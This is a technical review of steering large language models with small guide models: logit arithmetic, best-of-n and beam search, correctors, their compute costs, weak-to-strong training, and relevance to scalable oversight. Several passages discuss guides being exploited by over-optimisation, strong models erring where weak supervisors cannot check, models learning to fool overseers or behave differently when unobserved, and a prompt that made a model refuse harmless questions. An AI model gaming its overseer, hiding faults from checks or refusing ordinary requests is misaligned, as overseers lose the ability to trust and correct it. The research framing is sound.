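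Choosing among n candidate answers can make a fault at most n times as common as it is in the target's own answers. This limit matters most for rare faults. With 16 candidates, a fault that appears in one in a million of the target's answers can appear in at most 16 in a million. The limit does little against faults the target produces often. In the example at the start, 1% of answers exploited the guide, and a search over 64 candidates returned one of them almost half the time.

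Chunk-level beam search can move further from the target model with each chunk. With one partial answer kept and four continuations of each, ten chunks can move it up to 6.4 nats away, as far as best-of-n with about 1,600 complete answers. Zhou and colleagues rely on sampling from the target to keep the search near it, but this protects less as the answer gets longer. In Ding and colleagues' summary test, the search with a GPT-2 guide lowered Llama-2-7B-chat's score more than best-of-16 did, which is what over-optimisation would look like.

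### Why a large multiplier has no such limit

Logit arithmetic changes the target's token probabilities directly instead of choosing among texts the target has written. It multiplies each token's probability by $e^{\alpha\Delta}$ before rescaling, where $\Delta$ is the tuned guide's logit minus the untuned guide's and $\alpha$ is the multiplier on that difference.

Suppose the target gives a token a probability of one in a million, and the guides' logits differ by 3 for that token but agree on every other. At $\alpha=1$ the token's probability rises to about 20 in a million. At $\alpha=4$ it is 14%, and at $\alpha=5$ it is 77%. Best-of-16 can make an answer containing that token at most 16 times as likely. With a large enough $\alpha$, the token that tuning raised most becomes the most probable, whatever the target's prediction. Small models' estimates for very improbable tokens are also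 likely to be poor, so a difference of 3 may be mostly noise.

Earlier results fit this. Stronger steering eventually made answers less informative on TruthfulQA and lowered most quality measures for Xie and colleagues' image generator.

The filter from contrastive decoding can restore a limit by discarding tokens far less probable than the target's most probable token. But a strict filter would also block useful tokens that the untuned target would almost never produce, such as the hash signs in the maths answers.

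A limit on drift also doesn't control its direction, so a pair tuned toward bad behaviour still steers the target toward bad behaviour. The same amount of drift can do different amounts of harm depending on the method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning drifted far more than best-of-n for the same change in quality, and they note that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. The 1.84 nats at n = 16 therefore can't serve as a safe limit for logit arithmetic.

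### Whether a stronger target finds a weak guide's errors faster

A more capable target may run into a guide's errors sooner because it can write a wider range of convincing answers. Very few experiments test this by keeping the guide fixed and varying the target.

Gao and colleagues ran the most direct inference-time test of whether a larger target over-optimises faster against a weak guide. They used a reward model with 12 million weights to select answers from targets of 1.2B and 6B weights. The larger target gained less because it started out better, but its gold score, which stands for true quality, peaked at almost the same drift from its unguided output. The gap between the guide's score and the gold score was also almost the same. Results with a 3B reward model were similar. They had expected the larger model to over-optimise faster. One possible explanation they offer is that a larger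 model only imitates good human answers more accurately, which wouldn't make it better at exploiting the guide. They acknowledge that two sizes of a 2022 model are thin evidence.

Newer evidence from training is mixed. Raychev and colleagues trained writers of 0.6B to 8B against a fixed 4B judge for about 460 steps. When the judge reasoned before giving its verdict, the two smallest writers were still near their best at the end, the 4B writer peaked around step 320, and the 8B writer peaked around step 130 and then declined. When the judge gave only a verdict, larger writers reached higher quality across the range. The first result fits the worry that optimizing harder against a weak judge backfires, but a larger model may simply change more per step, so step counts don't measure drift. Raychev and colleagues identify no mechanism, and they didn't test best-of-n.

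A third kind of evidence is that a fixed checker can miss more errors when a stronger model writes the answers. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge one another's answers to problems with known solutions. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B. Weak models often made visible mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, while strong models reasoned consistently from an early mistake to a wrong answer.

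This limits how much selection can add. If the checker accepts every right answer, removing 68% of the errors raises a target's accuracy from 40% to 68%, while removing 17% raises it only from 80% to 83%. In the study itself, filtering helped weak and middling models most and added at most about 10 points for the strongest. The checkers were ordinary chat models that wrote out their reasoning, not tuned and untuned pairs, and the study didn't test whether quality eventually falls as the number of candidates increases.

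No experiment described here uses one small guide pair to steer targets of several sizes while raising the search effort or the multiplier step by step and measuring quality independently. Zhou and colleagues used the same 7B pairs on targets from 7B to 70B, but with 16 candidates for the small targets and 4 for the 70B ones, so their results can't show whether the target's size changes the point at which search starts to do harm.

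## Whether steering is worth its cost

Searching over more candidates also takes more compute, because the target has to generate each one. The other methods have running costs too, and some require access to the target that its owner may not sell.

### What each method needs from the target

| Method | What the user needs from the target |
|---|---|
| Weight extrapolation | All the weights, at two checkpoints |
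| Logit arithmetic, guides trained for the job | Logits for the whole vocabulary at every token |
| Small model writes the opening | The probability of each drafted token, then a continuation |
| Nudging | The top token's probability, and continuations of a half-written answer |
| Chunk-level beam search | Continuations of a half-written answer |
| Best-of-n, correctors | Finished answers |

A model with published weights meets all these needs, except that its developer may not have released the earlier checkpoint. Closed models have become harder to steer since Liu and colleagues steered GPT-3.5 using its five most probable tokens. Even then, the interface could not continue a half-written answer, so they could test only questions with one-token answers.

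OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not support log-probabilities or a custom sampling temperature. The November entry for GPT-6.2 mentions neither. Some older models return log-probabilities. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, includes a working request for the 20 most probable tokens from GPT-4.1 nano. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer got log-probabilities from those two models with reasoning switched off.

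Google made a similar change. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced support for log-probabilities of the chosen token and its top alternatives on Google's cloud service. Developers later reported that newer models did not return them. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned log-probabilities but 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not.

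Chunk-level search needs no probabilities, but the target model must be able to continue a partly written answer. Anthropic calls this prefill, and according to its documentation, such requests return an error on models that don't support it. Claude 4.6 and every later version lack prefill, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026).

So for several of the newest closed models, outsiders can use only the methods that work on finished answers. The rest of the cost comparison mainly concerns people who run open models on their own hardware.

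### Counting the computation

A rough measure of running cost is the number of weights the computer evaluates for each token the user receives. For a 70B target and 7B small models, the count is:

| Method | Billions of weights per output token | Relative to the target alone |
|---|---|---|
| Target alone, tuned directly, or with extrapolated weights | 70 | 1.0 |
| One guide trained for the job | 70 + 7 = 77 | 1.1 |
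| Corrector | 70 + 7 = 77 | 1.1 |
| Logit arithmetic with a pair | 70 + 7 + 7 = 84 | 1.2 |
| Nudging | up to 87.5 | up to 1.25 |
| Extrapolating logits from two 70B checkpoints | 140 | 2.0 |
| Best-of-16 with a 7B reward model | 16 × 77 = 1,232 | 17.6 |
| Chunk-level search with 16 candidates | 16 × 84 = 1,344 | 19.2 |

The Nudging figure assumes that the guide reads the whole answer and steps in at one token in ten, writing 16 tokens each time, although the program usually keeps only the first word. Chunk-level search takes less compute with fewer candidates. Zhou and colleagues used four for their 70B targets, which takes 4.8 times as much compute as running the target alone.

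The count leaves out several things, including the work of rereading earlier text. A running model normally caches its intermediate results for the text so far, so each new token takes one evaluation. A program that calls a remote service may have no such cache. Without one, if the program searches for a 600-token answer in 30-token chunks, the service has to reread 5,700 tokens of earlier text for every answer the program keeps, or 1,500 tokens with 100-token chunks.

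Steering also takes more computation when the models have different vocabularies. The byte-by-byte conversion that Hayase and colleagues devised needs an average of 0.72 extra token evaluations to cover the possible ways of dividing a text into tokens, compared with 2.09 for the next best exact method. A program that samples byte by byte has this overhead at every byte, so a four-byte token could require nearly three extra evaluations in each model, unless the program can reuse some of them.

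Correction also delays the response, because the corrector can't start until the target model has finished its draft. In tests by Mitchell and colleagues, a 70B model wrote about 9 tokens a second and a 7B model about 28. At those speeds, a 500-token draft takes 54 seconds and its correction another 18, so the user waits 54 seconds for the first word. A steered model would begin almost at once. Correcting one sentence at a time shortens the wait.

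A corrector adds little to the price of a response. OpenAI charges $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Sol and $0.50 for the smaller GPT-6 Luna. If Luna reads a 200-token prompt and a 500-token draft from Sol, then writes a 500-token revision, it adds about 6% to the price of the draft. This example is not evidence about quality, since Luna was not trained as a corrector.

### Measured speeds

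Measured slowdowns are mostly larger than the count suggests:

| Test | Relative cost by the count | Measured running time, relative to one model of the target's size |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy-tuning, 13B target, two 7B guides | 2.1 | 2.3 to 2.5 |
| Proxy-tuning, 70B target, two 7B guides | 1.2 | 1.4 to 1.6 |
| Emulated fine-tuning, 70B target, two 7B guides | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| The same with speculative decoding | | 0.6 |
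| ThinkLogit, 32B target, two 1.5B guides | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Nudging with caching, 70B target, one 7B guide | up to 1.25 | 1.15 |

Much of the extra time comes from running the models one after another. Liu and colleagues also tried running all three at once on separate graphics cards, which was about as fast as a single tuned model but used three cards instead of one. Zhang and colleagues needed no extra hardware, because their two 1.5B guides fitted on the two cards that already held the 32B target.

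Speculative decoding made emulated fine-tuning about 2.5 times faster without changing its output. The small tuned guide first writes a block of tokens. The target and the untuned guide then process the whole block in one pass, which gives the steered prediction at every position. The program keeps the tokens before the first one that differs from the steered prediction, replaces that token, and starts a new block.

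The tuned guide can draft tokens for the steered model because the two usually pick the same token. On one set of questions, drafting in blocks of eight raised speed from 6.1 tokens a second to 15.1. Blocks of 16 reached only 14.2, presumably because more drafted tokens were discarded. The 70B model alone ran at 9.3. A fair comparison would also give that model a small model to draft for it, which Mitchell and colleagues did not test.

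Proxy-tuning also leaves most tokens unchanged. It changed the 13B target's top-ranked token at 13.5% of positions in maths answers and 24.6% on the toxicity test, most often near the start. Steering only the first few tokens would save computation but has limited effect, because the untuned target tends to fall back into endless repetition.

Nudging uses the guide only where the target is uncertain. With caching, it adds about 15% to the 70B target's running time and proxy-tuning adds about 50%, so proxy-tuning probably takes about 1.3 times as long as Nudging. Fei and colleagues measured a ratio of nearly 19 on 100 maths problems (5,330 seconds for proxy-tuning and 286 for Nudging), but they called the models through an interface without caching. Without caching, proxy-tuning has to resend the whole text to three models for every token, while Nudging can generate long stretches in one call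 to the target.

Nudging also scored higher than proxy-tuning. On samples of 200 questions from each of eleven benchmarks, it averaged 58.0% against 53.2% with Llama-2, 70.9% against 61.2% with Gemma-2, and 42.0% against 36.3% with OLMo.

Steering might also reduce the number of attempts a hard problem needs. On AIME 2025, Zhang and colleagues found that four steered answers were more likely to include a correct one than 16 answers from the target model alone. At 1.3 times the cost per token, four steered answers would cost about a third as much as 16 unsteered ones of the same length. However, steered answers are longer, so the actual saving would be smaller.

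### Tuning the target instead

Steering avoids the large one-time computation of tuning a model directly, but adds a little computation for every token. Liu and colleagues tuned their 7B and 13B models on four 80-gigabyte graphics cards, but needed 256 of Google's TPU chips for the 70B model. Fei and colleagues cite the reinforcement-learning stage of Tülu 3 405B, which took 11,776 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s.

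If a guide added 10% to the computing time needed to run that model, the 11,776 card-hours saved on tuning would be used up after about 118,000 card-hours of use. A single machine with eight cards takes 20 months to reach that total, while a service with 100 such machines takes six days. The saving therefore matters to a small research group but hardly at all to a popular service, which would also get better answers from the tuned model on most tests.

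Light fine-tuning lowers the one-time cost. The usual method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes the target's weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix:

$$W'=W+BA$$

$B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and $B$ and $A$ share an inner dimension of 64, $B$ and $A$ together hold about 524,000 numbers, 3% of the 16.8 million in $W$. After training, the developer can add $BA$ into $W$, so the model runs at its normal speed. Training still has to run the whole target forwards and backwards. The QLoRA variant stores the frozen weights in four bits each, which shrinks a 70B model to about 35 gigabytes.

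Liu et al. and Zhang et al. compared steering with full tuning, not with LoRA, but their results show how much of full tuning's gain LoRA would have to preserve to beat steering. Steering achieved 98% of that gain on trivia questions with a 70B model, 76% on grade-school maths, and 45% on long reasoning. The long-reasoning figure is measured against a 32B model tuned on only 1,000 examples. LoRA probably beats steering easily on long reasoning, but the two look close on trivia.

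LoRA still requires training data and a machine that can train the large model, whereas steering can use a pair of small models that someone else has already tuned.

### Prompting with examples

The cheapest alternative is to put a few good answers in the prompt. Fei and colleagues compared Nudging with a fixed prompt containing three examples:

| | Llama-2-70B | Gemma-2-27B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
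| Eleven benchmarks, prompt with examples (% correct) | 47.6 | 59.8 | 16.2 |
| Eleven benchmarks, Nudging (% correct) | 57.9 | 70.3 | 40.8 |
| Open-ended requests, prompt with examples (GPT-4o's rating) | 4.39 | 4.45 | 3.25 |
| Open-ended requests, Nudging (GPT-4o's rating) | 4.24 | 4.41 | 3.28 |

Nudging clearly beat prompting on the benchmarks, and the two did about equally well on open-ended requests. But the prompt used the same general examples for every task. With OLMo, it led the model to refuse harmless questions and score zero on the coin-flipping puzzles. Examples written for the task can work much better than general ones. The untuned Gemma-2-27B scored higher on GSM8K with four worked maths problems in its prompt than with Nudging and no examples.

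The evidence on chat conflicts, because openings drafted by a small model did far better on AlpacaEval than prompts with examples. Zhang and colleagues' steering also beat a worked example on long reasoning.

A prompt also costs money each time the model processes it. At OpenAI's prices for GPT-6 Sol, adding 1,000 tokens of examples to the prompt raises the price of a 500-token answer by 40%, or by 4% if the service has cached them.

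On this evidence, someone who can run an open model but not train it should try task-specific examples first, and steer if the examples fall short and a suitable small model exists. Someone who can train the target model with LoRA has less reason to steer, except where steering comes close to full tuning.

### Stopgap or reusable part

Steering could serve as a stopgap until a tuned model is available, but most target models in these experiments already had tuned versions from their developers. The experiments used those versions as the yardstick, and a user could have downloaded them instead. Customers of closed models need steering most, and their options for tuning are shrinking. According to an email quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, OpenAI is winding down its tuning service, and existing customers can start new training jobs only until January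 6, 2027. Tessl (2026) notes that Google and Amazon still offer managed tuning of Gemini and Claude. Steering can't replace tuning at OpenAI if the company also withholds the output probabilities of the models that customers can no longer tune.

The other view is that a guide can be reused as the large models it steers are replaced. Fei and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-chat, from 2023, to steer the newer Gemma-2-27B. The combination beat Llama-2-70B-chat, the strongest tuned model in the guide's family, by 17 points on GSM8K and 10 on MMLU. ThinkLogit's guide and Aligner's correctors also worked on other developers' models. A team with its own preference data could train one small model and attach it to each new large model on the day of release.

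Google's own tuned version of Gemma-2-27B beat the combination by 20 and 8 points on the same tests, so reusing the old guide helped only someone who lacked that version or needed behaviour it didn't have.

Custom behaviour is the better argument for reuse. Mitchell and colleagues tuned one 7B model to be helpful and another to be harmless, then mixed their shifts in different proportions at inference time. Changing the proportions changed the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness without retraining, and applying the mixture to a 70B target gave better trade-offs than the 7B model did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a guide trained on private data could stay on the user's device and steer a model on a server. The server would have to send its logits for every token, which the newest commercial interfaces don't do.

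### Evidence of use

The speed tests above come from research prototypes. Zhang and colleagues' program queries its three models in turn, though they say a production system could serve them in parallel. None of the four papers that measured speed reports a deployed service.

Developers who miss log-probabilities don't necessarily want them for steering. The developer who tested GPT-5.1 and 5.2 wanted a confidence signal for classification labels, and a similar complaint about Google, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, also includes code for a classifier. These are only two posts, but they suggest why a provider might see little demand for full logits.

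Some commercial products run a second model to check the main one. Since October 2026, OpenAI has let some customers use a model to approve or deny an agent's tool requests based on the conversation's intent and the risk. This reviewer can block an action, but it doesn't change the main model's predictions or rewrite its answer.

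## How steering differs from training a strong model on weak labels

In a 2023 weak-to-strong experiment, Burns and colleagues trained a weak model on correct labels, then fine-tuned strong pretrained models on the labels it produced. They measured how much of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels this recovered. GPT-4 typically recovered half of the gap on language tasks, but the strong models usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

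Steering also uses a weaker model to improve a stronger one, but it works differently at almost every step:

| | Training on weak labels | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| What the weak model supplies | Labels for a fixed set of examples, before the strong model goes into use | A shift, score or correction for every answer, while the system runs |
| The strong model's weights | Change | Stay fixed |
| Once the weak model is gone | The strong model keeps what it learned, including any errors | The target writes as it did before |
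| How the weak model's errors enter | Through training, mixed with many correct labels | Directly into the answer the user is about to read |

The last row makes the most difference to how far a strong model can surpass a weak one.

### Learning past an error and resisting one

Suppose a weak model labels film reviews as positive or negative and gets one in five wrong at random. A strong model trained on those labels has already learned to distinguish praise from criticism in pretraining, and using that distinction is the easiest way to fit most of the labels. It will then sort new reviews better than the weak model does. But if the weak model marks every sarcastic review as positive, the strong model can learn that rule too.

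Burns and colleagues found that the strong models agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they had copied some errors. When the gap between the two models was large, the strong model's accuracy often rose early in training and began to fall before the model had seen all the data once. Yet larger strong models copied fewer errors than smaller ones. The researchers then added a term to the training loss that rewards the strong model for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest strong model, this raised the typical share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, and the strong model copied fewer errors.

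Training also gives developers time to examine the labels before using them. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents try to improve the training method, with a 0.5B model supervising a 4B one. One method the agents found estimates how often the weak labels are wrong in different situations, combines this with the strong model's own guesses, and trains on the corrected labels. It recovered 78% of the gap on a test of chat preferences, and the agents' best method recovered 97%. The best older method that the researchers tuned by hand recovered 23%. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which probably inflated their scores. When the researchers tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4.0 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise.

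Logit arithmetic has no stage at which errors can average out. Suppose the target prefers a right token to a wrong one by $m$ logits, and the guides' difference favours the wrong token by $d$. With strength $\alpha$, the right token's lead after steering is

$$m-\alpha d$$

If only these two tokens matter, the result depends on how sure the target was:

| Target's lead for the right token | Guides' shift toward the wrong one | Strength | Lead after steering | Probability of the right token |
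|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 27% |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | −1 | 27% |

If the target model favors the right token by 8 logits, a steering shift of 3 logits toward a wrong token leaves the right one ranked first. The same shift reverses a lead of 2 logits, and tripling its strength reverses the lead of 8 as well. Even when the right token stays first, only greedy decoding is certain to pick it. With the 8-logit lead and the 3-logit shift, sampling picks the wrong token 0.7% of the time, compared with 0.03% without steering. Over 100 tokens with the same shift against the right token, the chance of at least one mistake rises from 3% to 49%.

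The target also doesn't learn from being steered. If the guides make a wrong shift on some text, they will make it again whenever that text comes up, and good shifts on other text won't correct it.

Steering by logit arithmetic has one advantage when the small model has a fact wrong. If a weak labeller gives the wrong birthplace for a cellist, that error goes into the training data. Logit arithmetic subtracts the untuned guide's logits from the tuned guide's, which cancels mistakes the two share, so the errors that reach the large model's output are mainly those that tuning introduced or changed.

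Chunk-level beam search gives the target some protection from a bad guide, since the guide only chooses among the target's own texts, but a corrector gives it none. Steering is still easier to repair, because replacing a bad guide takes effect at once, while a strong model trained on bad labels needs more training or a return to an earlier checkpoint.

### Two measures that look alike

Papers on steering report the gap closed, and papers on weak labels report the performance gap recovered (PGR). Both usually fall between 0 and 100%, and both divide by a gap that ends at the tuned strong model:

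$$\text{gap closed}=\frac{\text{steered target}-\text{untuned target}}{\text{tuned target}-\text{untuned target}}$$

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{strong model trained on weak labels}-\text{weak model}}{\text{strong model trained on correct labels}-\text{weak model}}$$

The gap closed measures how well steering replaces tuning the target. PGR measures how far the strong model gets beyond its weak supervisor. The two can disagree badly about the same system. The table applies both to the 70B Llama 2 results of Liu and colleagues, with the 7B guide in the role of the weak model:

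| Task (% correct) | Untuned target | Guide alone | Steered target | Tuned target | Gap closed | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, guide tuned on trivia | 45.2 | 55.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 | 98% | 95% |
| Grade-school maths, chat guide | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% | 31% |
| Data-science code, code guide | 43.9 | 53.6 | 50.6 | 67.6 | 28% | −21% |

On code, steering closed more than a quarter of the gap and still left the user worse off than with the guide alone.

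PGR has the opposite weakness, because it ignores where the strong model started. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval of 13.8% for a 3B model and 32.3% for a 7B model. After training on the 3B model's answers, the 7B model had 17.8%. Its PGR is positive because it still beat its supervisor, even though the training almost halved its win rate. Burns and colleagues started from pretrained models, where such a loss is less likely. But they found that for their largest models, a prompt with five correctly labelled examples often did about as well as fine-tuning on correct labels. A good prompt may therefore have been enough to produce some of the improvement that a high PGR attributes to weak supervision.

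### Training on the small pair's signal

The two approaches can be combined by training the strong model on the signal that steering takes from a tuned and untuned pair of small models. Zhou and colleagues tried this in a preliminary experiment on film reviews, using reinforcement learning to train larger models on the implicit reward of a GPT-2 pair. The larger models wrote more positive reviews than the tuned GPT-2. Giving the reward every few tokens worked better than giving it once at the end.

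Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, developed a simpler method, WSPO, which needs no reinforcement learning. It trains the strong model $\pi_\theta$ to change its probability for each answer in proportion to the change in the small pair, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\left(\gamma\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\text{large}}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ft}}^{\text{small}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\text{small}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2\right]$$

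where $|y|$ is the answer's length. If tuning made an answer 7.4 times as probable under the small model, the second log ratio is 2. With $\gamma=1$, the loss is zero when the strong model's log ratio is also 2, and with $\gamma=0.5$ it is zero at 4. So $1/\gamma$ plays the part that the strength $\alpha$ plays in logit arithmetic. WSPO aims at the same reweighted distribution over whole answers that logit arithmetic approximates one token at a time, although its loss leaves out the normalising constant. The training data can be any set of answers, with no need for preferred and rejected pairs.

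The small pair was Qwen2-1.5B before and after DPO on UltraFeedback, and the strong model was Qwen2-7B. Arena-Hard is a set of difficult user requests on which a judge model compares answers with those of a reference model:

| Arena-Hard win rate (%) | 1.5B before DPO | 1.5B after DPO | 7B at the start | 7B tuned with DPO | 7B trained with WSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's instruction-tuned versions | 2.4 | 4.0 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 49.6 |
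| Pretrained versions after supervised fine-tuning | 0.9 | 2.6 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 29.0 |

In the first row, a pair whose own score rose by 1.6 points raised the strong model's score by 9.9, while DPO on the same data did not improve it. Zhu and colleagues call this amplification and say they can't explain it. Part of it comes from measuring in percentage points. Going from 2.4% to 4.0% multiplies the odds of winning by 1.7, and going from 39.7% to 49.6% multiplies them by 1.5, so in odds the strong model gained slightly less than the small one. In the second row, the strong model gained more on both scales, with its odds rising 7.3-fold compared with 2.9-fold for the small model. The strength setting $\gamma$ may also contribute. In a separate dialogue test, the strong model did best with $\gamma$ below 1, which trains it to move further than the pair did.

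A 0.5B pair still raised the 7B model to 45.0, even though DPO had not visibly improved the 0.5B model. But a pair made up of the pretrained 1.5B model and its fully instruction-tuned version raised the pretrained 7B model only from 7.7 to 9.3, so most of what instruction tuning teaches did not transfer.

WSPO's headline result has not held up on other models. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* retested the method with pairs of 3B models, and WSPO lowered the Arena-Hard score of Qwen2.5-7B from 40.1 to 33.7 and that of Llama-3-8B from 25.2 to 16.9. The tuned 3B Qwen model scored 44.3 by itself, well above the 7B model it guided. The paper proposes a competing method, and a different $\gamma$ might have given better scores, but the losses are too large to be noise.

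The competing method, ConG, uses the pair of small models to write answers for training the strong model. At each step, it favours tokens that tuning made more probable in the small model and discards any that the tuned model rates very unlikely. The strong model is first trained to imitate these answers, then trained with DPO to prefer the pair's answers to its own. This raised Qwen2.5-7B from 40.1 to 61.2 and Llama-3-8B from 25.2 to 43.3. Training the Qwen model to imitate the tuned 3B model's ordinary answers gave only 40.7. The comparison suggests that the change produced by tuning is a better guide for the strong model than the tuned small model itself, which is also the premise of logit arithmetic.

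### Errors where the weak model cannot check

A strong model trained by a weak one may behave well only where the weak model can tell good behaviour from bad. *Super(ficial)-Alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) used a weak model's labels to train strong models to tell harmless answers from harmful ones. Repeating the training with a competing goal, such as helpfulness, made the strong models misjudge some cases they would otherwise have got right. The paper's deception score is the share of these new errors that occur where a strong model trained on correct labels is confident and the weak model is not.

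The scores were around 0.2 or higher in every setting, exceeded 0.5 in some, and rose as the gap between the models widened. Inserting a middle-sized model between the weak and the strong one lowered the scores somewhat. The term "deception" suggests intent, which these tests don't establish. The weak model's labels are least reliable in the cases it is unsure about, so a competing goal would influence any model most easily there. A stronger model is also confident about more of those cases, although Yang and colleagues found that the score grew faster than the number of such cases.

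A frozen target can't learn from its guide which faults the guide misses, but selection can still leave mostly those faults in the output. Suppose 10% of a target's answers contain a fault the guide can detect, and an independent 10% contain a fault it can't. If the guide picks one of four answers and avoids detectable faults whenever it can, those faults fall to one in 10,000 answers, while undetectable faults stay at 10%. Anyone who then checks the system with the same guide will find almost nothing wrong. Logit arithmetic has a similar limit. Where tuning taught the small model nothing relevant, the shift is close to zero, so the target behaves almost as it would without steering.

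Over-optimisation could also make hidden faults more common than in the target's unsteered output. The target may have learned from an earlier supervisor to behave differently where nobody can check, and steering would leave that in place. To test for these problems directly, researchers could adapt the design of Yang and colleagues. They would sort questions by whether the guide is confident on them, then count the target's errors in each group with and without steering.

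### Whether steering is weak-to-strong generalization

Zhou and colleagues call weak-to-strong search "an instance of weak-to-strong generalization" because its 7B guides improved the target models, most of which were stronger than the guides. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* uses the term just as broadly and lists emulated fine-tuning as one algorithm for weak-to-strong generalization.

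Others treat steering as a way of combining models. Liu and colleagues describe proxy-tuning as an ensemble, which adds together the predictions of several models. The WSPO paper puts steering under "inference-time alignment" and discusses weak-to-strong generalization separately. Even Zhou and colleagues write that logit arithmetic and best-of-n "mainly interpolate between weak and strong models", and reserve the term weak-to-strong generalization for their own search. But some results go beyond interpolation. On grade-school maths, an 8B Llama model steered by a 1B guide scored more than 20 points higher than either model alone.

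In the 2023 experiment, "generalization" refers to what a strong model does on new inputs after learning from imperfect labels. The term doesn't fit steering in that sense, because the strong model learns nothing and the weak model runs on every input. It does fit WSPO and ConG, where the strong model works alone after training. Using the term more broadly to include steering also makes some sense, because both lines of work test whether a weaker model's signal can produce output better than the weaker model could write.

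The word "weak" can also mislead, since Xie and colleagues use it for a small image generator that, once tuned, scored higher on GenEval than the large model it steered.

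## Whether steering by small models bears on overseeing superhuman AI

A system more capable than the people in charge of it could write plans, proofs and code that they cannot check. Scalable oversight is the study of ways to supervise such a system. Training on weak labels began as a small-scale way to study this problem. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) describes the analogy, in which a small language model stands in for the human and a large one for the superhuman system. Some researchers extend the analogy to steering. If a 7B guide can improve a 70B target, then people, or a small model that people trust, might be able to improve a system more capable than they are.

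### The argument for relevance

The main claim is that an overseer can help without understanding everything the stronger system knows. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, note that users already do this. Someone who can't solve a problem can still point out that an answer ignores one of the conditions, and a capable model can work out the rest. Ding and colleagues worry that the behaviour of large models may outgrow what human annotators can judge, and object that training on weak labels gives no control once a model is in use. In an appendix on the subject, Ji and colleagues propose combining weak and strong models for "reliable and scalable supervision". *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) states the same hope for training, that weak oversight can reliably bootstrap a stronger system so that people don't have to supervise superhuman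 systems unaided.

Another argument is that people could trust a small model more easily than a large one. Steinhardt (2026) argues in *Oversight Foundation Models* that AI behaviour is becoming too complex for people to tell whether a system is doing what they intended, and that developers should train AI assistants to find out. A co-founder of the research group Transluce argues in a 2026 post, *Oversight Assistants Turning Compute into Understanding*, that skill at oversight can be partly separated from general ability. Transluce tuned an 8B Llama model to describe which inputs make a neuron in another model fire. Its descriptions predicted the neurons' activity better than those of GPT-4, which is probably about ten times as large. A reply under the post adds that small overseers are less likely than frontier models to have strange emergent properties. Small models are also easier to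 inspect. In the Aligner experiments, for example, researchers found one internal direction that controls how much a corrector rewrites.

Steering also leaves the strong model's weights unchanged, so removing a bad guide restores the original model. The strong model gets no training signal from its overseer, which matters because a model trained against an overseer can learn to fool it. A commenter on the Transluce post suggests that a model would learn less about its overseer if developers used the overseer only for audits, and steering has the same advantage.

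Ji and colleagues give up this advantage in their own proposal, in which the corrector revises answers and the strong model is then fine-tuned on the revisions. After supervised fine-tuning on revised answers, a 70B Alpaca model's answers beat its original ones by a net 8% on helpfulness and 62% on harmlessness. With DPO instead of supervised fine-tuning, a 7B Alpaca model lost a net 51% on helpfulness, which Ji and colleagues attribute to evasive answers. According to the notes to the results, a 7B model wrote all the original answers. The 70B model therefore learned from corrections of a much smaller model's work, so the experiment doesn't closely match a weak overseer correcting a strong system.

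Other developers of these methods claim less. Xu and colleagues call their results weak-to-strong generalization, but they say they use a small guide because tuning a 70B model costs too much. Zhou and colleagues list saving compute first and weak-to-strong generalization second.

### What the tests take for granted

Most published tests steer a target model toward behavior it is already capable of and has often been trained to produce. Zhou and colleagues improved Llama-3-70B-Instruct's chat answers by choosing among its own continuations. Meta had already trained that model to give answers users like, so the guide and the target's training pushed in the same direction. Zhou and colleagues say it remains open whether their search can do more than tailor a model's existing skills to human preferences.

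Supporters can fairly reply that steering is meant to draw out existing ability. A superhuman system would already be able to solve the problem, so the overseer would only have to get it to do so. This answers doubts about ability, but it is a weaker answer to doubts about aims. Oversight matters most when training has given a system aims its overseers don't want, and no steering experiment described so far used such a system as its target. The targets were ordinary pretrained or chat models with no aims that conflicted with the steering.

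Every test also had some way of telling which answer was better. In the tests with GPT-2 guides, the known gold reward that scored the results had also labelled the guides' training data. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, and its reference answers beat those of every target that Zhou and colleagues steered. GPT-4 and human raters judged the answers for Aligner, and quality inspectors agreed with crowd workers on 82% of a sample, so people could evaluate these answers reasonably well. With a superhuman system, there would be no stronger judge, and many of its answers could not be checked against a known truth.

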